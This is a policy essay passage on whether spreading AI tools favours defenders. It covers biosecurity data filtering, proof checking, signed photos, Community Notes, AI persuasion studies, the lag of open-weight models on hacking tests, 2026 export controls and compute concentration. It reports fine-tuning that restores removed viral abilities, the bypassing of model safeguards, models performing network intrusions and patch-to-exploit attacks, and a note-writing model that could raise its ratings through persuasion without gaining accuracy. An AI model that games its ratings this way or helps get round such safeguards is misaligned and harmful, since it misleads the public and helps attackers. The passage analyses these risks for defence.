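According to The Tech, the journal rejected the first version of the *Science* paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce. Horvitz then endowed a non-profit group, IBBIS, to decide how much to share with each applicant. It was the first time *Science* had accepted tiered access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the data and code are divided into tiers by how dangerous they could be. Scientists apply with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews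 each request.

The defenders-first approach is most convincing in this case. Screening software is one part of biological defence that people can patch, and a few suppliers could install the patch before the public learned of the problem. The drawback of the secrecy is that most scientists can't check the most sensitive results for themselves.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Developers could also publish a design model after leaving hazardous data out of its training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the tree of life, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins and saw a similar drop in performance.

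People can partly undo the removal of hazardous data from a model's training set. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it got better at predicting both viral sequences it hadn't seen and changes that help the Covid virus escape immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites testers who got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts, although the model's developers had removed the relevant data.

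The results for chatbots are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering would therefore hinder a determined group that already has the right documents much less than it would a novice.

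Filtering works best if the excluded data is hard to get, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling access to the data itself through five biosecurity data levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and would carry no restrictions. The next two would introduce download logging, then identity checks. The two highest levels cover data on what makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment, and the very highest is reserved for variants that are worse than the natural virus. Scientists would have to analyse data from these two levels inside secure computing centres, and only results that passed a check could leave.

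The plan could make open models safer, since someone who downloaded one would lack the data to restore its dangerous abilities. However, it covers only new data, not the viral genomes that are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also say they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the dangerous skills from ordinary sequences alone. Some models already predict viral fitness using only sequences.

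### Laboratories in poorer countries

Restrictions may keep these tools from the scientists who most need them. A laboratory in a poor country may be the first to see a new virus, but have few publications and no ties to a famous university to show a reviewer. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues that responsible openness and fair access to computing power and data are essential.

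Downloadable models do little for laboratories that lack the hardware and skill to run them. The provider of a hosted model supplies both, so Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can widen access as well as control it. They want funders to pay for the computing. Some of the experts they consulted asked for free or cheap access for every legitimate user, and wanted people rather than automatic checks to judge applications.

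Hosting works well for a laboratory that only wants to run a model, but not where the internet connection fails, or where scientists need to adapt the model to a local disease and the host doesn't allow it. It also leaves foreign scientists dependent on the host's government. One expert told Carter and Butchello that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

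Applicants need some protection against slow or unfair decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months, and that their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. For pathogen data, they propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. A platform for design tools could adopt the same rules and publish its refusal rates by country. Foreign scientists might also trust an international host such as IBBIS more than an American government laboratory.

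### The rows that remain disputed

Few people object to sharing software for outbreak, wastewater or metagenomic analysis, though there may be disagreement about publishing local settings. Sharing structure prediction models is only mildly disputed, because hosted access already meets most users' needs and older models are public.

The dispute over DNA screening tools is whether keeping them secret prevents more harm than releasing them openly. Governments could gather evidence by arranging harmless test orders with companies in many countries and comparing how many each system catches. They should also count the companies that use no screening system. If open software gets many companies to screen that otherwise wouldn't, its benefits probably outweigh what attackers learn from a list of hazards that are already public. This argument doesn't apply to a detailed list of unpublished hazards.

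Giving everyone AI tools for vaccine and antibody design is disputed because the knowledge these tools provide can also help someone make a virus harder to stop. Tiered access is reasonable, since relatively few teams can take a design through trials and manufacturing. The case for letting everyone download the strongest models would improve if hosted platforms turned away many competent scientists or failed during outbreaks.

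General design models are the hardest to decide on, because the same model may help thousands of scientists with harmless work and also be useful to an attacker. If a developer has removed data from training to limit a model's abilities, it should have outsiders try to restore those abilities before it releases the weights, using public data and a realistic budget. If they succeed cheaply, the developer should treat the model as though the data had never been removed, and offer hosted access instead of releasing the weights.

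## Tools for checking software, media and claims

A tool that only checks other people's work gives an attacker very little help, unlike a biological design model, so supporters of broad access often treat checking tools as the safest to give away. In Buterin's story about 2042, people share readings from their air testers, and their AI assistants check mathematical proofs that the software keeps those readings private.

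Checking an answer can also take much less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 do, even if they don't trust the person who suggested them. When checking is this easy, a clinic with a laptop can check the work of a company with a data centre. This is possible for some properties of software and for the origin of a photograph, but much harder for an argument.

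### Proofs about software

Testing shows only that a program worked on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification can cover every possible input, and it has three steps:

1. Somebody writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small program, the proof checker, confirms that every step of the proof is valid.

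A proof checker rejects invalid steps even if a hostile AI wrote the proof, so users have to trust the checker but not the proof's author. Developers therefore keep the checker small enough for experts to inspect. Lean (2026), a programming language and proof system, has several independent checkers, so one can catch another's mistakes.

The proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists as landmarks CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, and seL4, the verified core of an operating system. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that its proof for roughly 8,700 lines of C had taken about 20 person-years, including time spent building some of the tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand.

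AI is starting to verify software. The blog kirancodes describes how ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, without human help. According to Lean, lean-zip passed the test suite. The agents also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit returns the original.

zlib is real, useful software, but it is easier to verify than an operating system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* notes that earlier tests of AI provers included almost no programs that do several things at once while sharing memory. Operating systems do this constantly, so success with zlib doesn't show that AI could have done those 20 person-years of work.

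### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what its specification states. The compression theorem would also be true of a program that returned the data unchanged, and it doesn't cover damaged or malicious files made by other programs. *AIProver* (2026) concerns translating written mathematics into Lean. Lean confirms that the proof is valid and complete, while a separate judge decides whether the formal version means the same thing as the original. For a hospital's software, someone who understands the hospital has to make that judgment.

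The code around the verified part can also fail. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that someone used Claude to test lean-zip with odd inputs and found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the verified code. This is encouraging evidence for the proof, but an attacker could still use either bug.

Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware works as described, but some memory chips don't. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same places in memory so rapidly that it changes data stored nearby. Even a perfect proof gives no protection against this attack if it assumes that reading memory can't change the data nearby.

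Most software has never been proved correct, and AI is quickly adding more such software. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes that Anthropic used AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux, but nobody has proved it correct. De Moura warns that companies are rewriting software with AI and that no one is formally verifying the result. Reducing the cost of proofs won't solve this problem if the cost of producing unverified code falls even faster.

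Developers can give everyone a proof checker with almost no risk. An AI that writes the proofs is riskier, because the point where a proof fails may reveal a flaw that an attacker can use. Defenders can benefit from that AI without running it themselves, by taking a finished proof from a company they distrust and checking it on their own machine.

### Signed photographs

Cryptographic provenance lets people check where a photograph came from. A camera calculates a short fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key stored inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing software can add a signed record of what it changed, and an industry standard called C2PA specifies how to store these records.

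A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has altered the file since, but the picture can still mislead. A person can stage a scene, photograph a fake on a screen, or put a false caption under a genuine picture. A thief who extracts a camera's key can also sign forgeries with it. But a forger who has only his own key can't make a picture appear to come from a news agency.

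A missing signature doesn't by itself prove that a picture is fake, because many cameras don't sign pictures and a screenshot or a website can remove the signature. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake, none of the fakes has a trusted signature, and 5% of the genuine ones do. An unsigned picture then has a 10.5% chance of being fake, barely above the original 10%. If 95% of the genuine pictures had trusted signatures, the chance would be 69%.

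Provenance tools become more useful as more people have them, which is an argument for building them into every phone for free. But as signing became normal, unsigned pictures would look more suspicious, including those from honest people who can't or won't sign, such as a witness who removes the provenance record to stay anonymous.

### Notes that opponents agree on

A signature can't tell readers whether a caption is true. On X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority could let the larger political side win every dispute, so the system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe the method, which in simplified form predicts each rating as

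μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for slant, and X shows the note if i_n is high enough.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are +1 on the right and −1 on the left. Eighty right-leaning raters call a note helpful (1), and 20 left-leaning raters call it unhelpful (0). A slant of 0.5 explains every rating, so the note's helpfulness score is zero despite 80% approval. A second note that 75% of each side finds helpful has no slant and scores 0.25. The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI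 Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

The notes work well once people see them. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't, using data from October 2022 to June 2024. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average, though by less for political posts and influential accounts. (Miller and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 46%, by Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*.)

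But the notes usually arrive late. The median note in Chuai and colleagues' data appeared 18.1 hours after the post, whereas posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. Notes reduced reposts by only 14.9%, counting those made before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

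The 14.9% average also covers only posts that got a note, and many misleading posts never get one. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 90% of proposed notes are never published. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled got a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

### What AI-written notes have changed

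Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI programs that propose Community Notes, while people still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of labour.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report that the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86% by September 2026. The company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes drafts that get poor early ratings. It can often start sooner than volunteers, but half of the posts in its largest feed were more than three hours old when they reached it, and people still had to rate the notes after that. More notes should reduce the spread of false posts, but the 86% figure doesn't measure how many reposts they prevented.

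Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones on the same posts. Centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with strong views, especially on the right, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker think this comparison is unfair because the AI's notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. They don't work for X, but they had helped its team design the system.

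A few operators now heavily influence which posts get corrected. Indicator found that eight bots were writing half of the notes, and complained that power was moving to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Volunteers can still reject a bad note, but they can't approve a note that nobody has written. X has published the code for its note writer, so outsiders can copy the method, though it relies on X's Grok models.

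### Why persuasion may favour the attacker

Wei Dai warned that one field favouring attackers could be enough for disaster, and he thinks manipulation may be such a field. Developers can use trial and error to train an AI to change people's minds, because it is easy to check whether a person now agrees. An AI that protects people has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a precise test for that. Cutting people off from all outside messages would protect them but also stop them learning from anyone else.

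Community Notes partly addresses this problem by giving defenders a score to aim for, based on how helpful raters find a note. X trains one of its models on these ratings. But the ratings also measure approval, so a model could raise its score by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Requiring notes to cite sources helps if raters open those sources.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence about how persuasive AI could be if misused. It reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat in which a human or an AI argued for it. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had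 chatted about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

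The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

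Listeners were almost completely unable to tell when claims were false. The correlation between the accuracy of a persuader's claims and whether the listener suspected lying was only 0.05. Checking claims is also slower than making them, unlike in the multiplication example, where the checker had the easy job. At five minutes per claim, a person would need over three hours to check 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation.

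The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Participants were paid to hold a long conversation with a stranger, which few people would do with a political campaign's chatbot. But one conversation is weak evidence about the effect of an AI that someone talks to every day.

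The result supports the first half of Wei Dai's argument, that AI can become very good at persuasion. It is much weaker evidence for the second half, because the experiments didn't give listeners an AI to help them. As one possible defence, a messaging service could limit the length and speed of messages from strangers, which doesn't require judging what is true. That might remove the AI's advantage over a good debater, but an attacker could still run a million AI debaters at once.

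### Testing readers who have help

Proof checkers and signed records of origin favour defence now, because their checks have definite answers that attackers can't change by being more persuasive. Open-ended persuasion doesn't yet have a check like this. An AI assistant could look up claims much faster than a person, and Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check the claims in their transcripts. But a persuader can mislead with true claims by leaving out inconvenient ones, and relying on an assistant gives somebody else a chance to persuade the reader.

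Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with some additions:

- Give some listeners no help, some a tool that checks facts, and some an assistant that also supplies missing counterarguments.
- Have the persuading AI argue for conclusions that the evidence supports in half of the conversations, and for false ones in the other half.
- Let its developers train it against the assistant, as a real attacker would.
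- Secretly bias the assistant in one group, to see whether people notice (and tell them afterwards).
- Ask everyone again several months later.

The important measure is how much further people move towards supported conclusions than towards false ones. Suppose listeners without help move 13 points towards either kind. An assistant that cuts both figures to four has only made people harder to persuade, whereas one that cuts movement towards false conclusions to three, while people still move 12 points towards supported ones, has protected them. About 1,000 conversations per group should be enough to detect a difference that large, since Hackenburg and colleagues used groups of roughly that size and measured gaps to within about 1.5 points.

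If the assistant still worked after attackers had trained against it, the case for giving everyone one would be strong, preferably with a choice of suppliers. If it failed, or if people followed the biased version just as readily, wide access would give whoever controls the assistants another way to influence the public.

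## How long restriction can hold

If attackers benefit more than defenders when both have the same tools, as may be the case with viruses and persuasion, there is a good reason to restrict those tools. But restriction helps only while it lasts, and Saxe calls it "a losing battle" because open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones.

### Why capabilities spread

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper for two reasons: chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) calculations, and those calculations produce a model with performance

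p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their calculations per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the calculations needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the training cost about 3.6-fold a year. This fits their example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, since at these rates the 2021 cost would be about $6.

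Cheaper training has two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given capability costs less, so more people can afford to train a model that has it.
- **Performance effect:** the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first.

Suppose a model that can break into company networks costs $100 million to train today. At the same rate of decline, a company with $10 million could train one in under two years, and a group with $1 million in a little over three and a half. By then, $100 million would buy training that costs $10 billion today, so a leader still spending that much would be far ahead. Leaders have also spent more over time. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4.

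These dates apply only to people who train their own models. Once any developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use it without paying to train one. How soon a capability spreads therefore depends mostly on how far the best open-weight developers are behind the leaders.

### When a lead protects people

A lead is useful in software because the leader can use the stronger model to find and fix a program's flaws before criminals get a model that could find them. Pilz and colleagues think advanced models could protect people this way even as older capabilities spread.

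This doesn't work if the harm needs only a fixed level of capability. Suppose designing a toxin takes a model that scores 60 on some scale. Once attackers have such a model, a defender whose model scores 90 is no better off than one whose model scores 70, unless the extra ability leads to a cure. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Some biological models also need little compute even when they are first trained. Training AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation that training GPT-3 did, so a government that watched only the largest training runs would miss a model like it.

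A lead can also disappear when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve while everyone else caught up. If finding software flaws has a similar ceiling, the leaders' remaining advantage will be the ability to run more copies of their AI systems. That could be enough in software, where defenders who fix flaws promptly do well once both sides can find them all.

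The lead also belongs to AI companies, not to the clinics and water companies that need protection. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies may not build defences unless governments pay them to, and that some defences would need intrusive permissions. An AI that protects people from manipulation, for example, might have to read their private messages.

### Measuring the lag

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

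That test favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

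*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models. Each model attempted 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others suited to someone with over ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

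AISI also put the models in a simulated company network where an intruder must complete 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is therefore too short for V4-Pro on this test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

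AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and later results don't support the idea that it will soon vanish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind.

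| What was measured | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, over 7 for V4-Pro |
| Hacking index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag grew between July and October. They also measure how long ago a closed model reached a certain level, which is different from the size of the current lead, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out. On the index it uses, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. AISI similarly notes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026,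 and that the lag behind February's models doesn't predict when an open model will match them.

### From a supercomputer to a laptop

Buterin expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. That estimate looks far too long for running a finished model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer, but it is very unlikely to be four years longer.

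Five years may be too short for laptops to catch up with today's large data centres in training models. A large AI data centre has more than 10,000 times the computing power of a laptop, and at the rates Pilz and colleagues cite, training costs fall about 570-fold in five years. A 10,000-fold fall would take over seven years. Buterin's proposed limit on industrial chips would therefore be better at delaying new models than at stopping people from using published ones.

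Attackers don't need to own the hardware. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models.

### Whether six months is enough

Six months is plenty of time for Chrome's developers, who can fix a flaw and release the update within days, and for volunteers to fix one serious flaw in their project, which takes about two weeks. It is far too short for the volunteers to clear their whole backlog, which would take nearly four years at the 2026 pace. A water company that needs three years to replace its control equipment would be exposed for the remaining two and a half, while the attackers' models kept improving.

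A lag also gives little protection once attackers can study a public fix. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An open model half a year behind can therefore be good enough to attack a well-maintained browser, and a longer lag for the best models wouldn't change that.

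None of these measurements covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. Even the first covid-19 vaccine took almost 11 months, and vaccine makers can't start on a new virus before it appears. In biology, defenders would have to use the six months for measures they can take before then, such as stockpiling masks and updating DNA screening. Installing air-cleaning equipment in most public buildings would almost certainly take years. So would equipping most people with cameras that digitally sign their pictures, since people usually keep their phones for longer than six months.

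### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group. The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, a problem Anthropic called narrow.

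According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It covered foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone instead of trying to separate customers by nationality, which would have been hard because many people reach a model through their employer's software or through automated tools that call it for them.

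The freeze ended in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic limited customers to half their usual weekly use until 7 July. In return for the reversal, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It also said it would let federal authorities test future models before release, which could give defenders more warning.

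The case shows that a government can stop the use of a hosted model almost overnight, but it can't do the same with published weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while both American models were unavailable, and people around the world could download it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so the controls did withhold capabilities that attackers couldn't get from Z.AI. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

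The controls also took the models away from defenders. Eighteen days is 8% to 15% of a four-to-seven-month lead. Defenders lost less than that, because they could still use Anthropic's other models and some got Mythos back early. Nobody has published evidence that the freeze prevented an attack. The Next Web treats the reported fear that a China-linked group might get access as unconfirmed, since it comes from anonymous sources.

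### What a temporary delay is worth

A delay can help even if everyone knows it will end. Suppose defences take D months to build once defenders get a new capability, and attackers get the same capability L months after the defenders do. If the defenders start work at once, people are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is larger. With defences that take nine months, a six-month lag cuts the exposure from nine months to three. If the defenders wait until the attackers catch up, the lag postpones the nine months of exposure but doesn't shorten it.

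Saxe wants to "shape diffusion" so that defenders benefit more, but thinks that stopping it would take more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. This is a good objection to a lasting American ban, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. It is weaker against a delay of a few months, which the existing lag provides without China's agreement. Chinese developers may also hold back weights for their own reasons, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

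Buterin makes the opposite case when he defends a pause of one to two years. He says a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid-19 vaccines are some evidence for this, but vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, so the emergency sped up that work by a factor of roughly ten, not a hundred. Months are enough for people who can act quickly and already know what to do, but extra effort does little for an organisation that can't shut down its equipment to replace it.

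If no defence is in sight, a delay only postpones the harm. Postponing it still has some value, but Pilz and colleagues expect a long pause to get harder to maintain as more people become able to train the dangerous model.

### The encryption precedent

Opponents of restriction can point to American controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and most foreigners a version with weak encryption. In 1995, a French researcher broke one of the weak version's keys in about eight days, using spare time on ordinary research computers.

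Determined people had little trouble getting strong encryption despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991, and supporters later exported its code as printed books and scanned it back into computers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, but they still weakened security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys once required in exported software.

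The controls worked for years against ordinary foreigners, who mostly used whatever browser they were given, but failed against the people with the strongest reasons to evade them. If controls on a dangerous AI model followed the same pattern, they would restrict ordinary users but miss the few determined attackers who are the main worry.

The comparison with encryption works well for published weights, which people can copy as easily as PGP. It works poorly for hosted models. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but nobody can rebuild Mythos 5 from a description of it. Encryption is also mostly a defensive tool, so the case for restricting it was always weak. A better precedent for AI would be a tool that is useful for attack and hard to copy.

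Researchers could test the competing claims by following one dangerous capability at a time. For example, Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, has completed AISI's 32-step network attack, whereas GLM-5.2 typically stalled partway through. Researchers could measure how much time passes before an open-weight model also completes the attack, and how many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found are still unpatched on that day. If open models need a year or more, restriction lasts longer than the average lag suggests. If they need six months and most of the flaws are still unpatched, defenders didn't use their head start.

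## Whether spreading tools prevents monopoly when compute stays concentrated

A few companies could still dominate after good AI models have spread. An AI company's power comes partly from its model's weights, which an open release gives away. The rest comes from its data, its hold on users, and its compute, the computing power needed to run the model and train the next one.

| What an owner can hold | What publishing the weights changes |
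|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can have a copy, and the owner can't take it back |
| Compute to run the model | Nobody gets more of it, but users can choose whose machines to rent |
| Compute to train the next model | Nothing, though others can adapt the published model cheaply |
| Data | Usually little, since developers seldom publish training data, but users can keep their own data at home |
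| Channels to users | Little, since people tend to stay with the product they already use |

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that claims about open AI often draw attention away from this concentration. They accept that open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, but conclude that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power in the industry. A company that rents out data centres can gain by giving a model away, because anyone who runs the model needs hardware to run it on. Several signatories of the 2026 open-weights letter, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, rent out data centres or sell the chips used in them.

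### Who owns the compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on about 500 large AI systems. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. About 75% of total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

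Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that, measured by chips, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rent abroad.

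The owners aren't always the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google rents much of its own to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
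| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nobody has a monopoly, and anyone who wants to run an open model can rent compute from several providers. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the rest. If they started with a combined 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and such growth would require an enormous increase in spending on data centres.

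The companies also depend on each other in ways that you can't see by counting competitors. Google, for instance, supplies much of Anthropic's compute and also sells a rival model. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

### What more compute buys

Two people with the same model weights can get very different results if one has the compute to run more copies or let each copy work for longer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an open-weight model solved 15.9% of a set of real software repair problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each.

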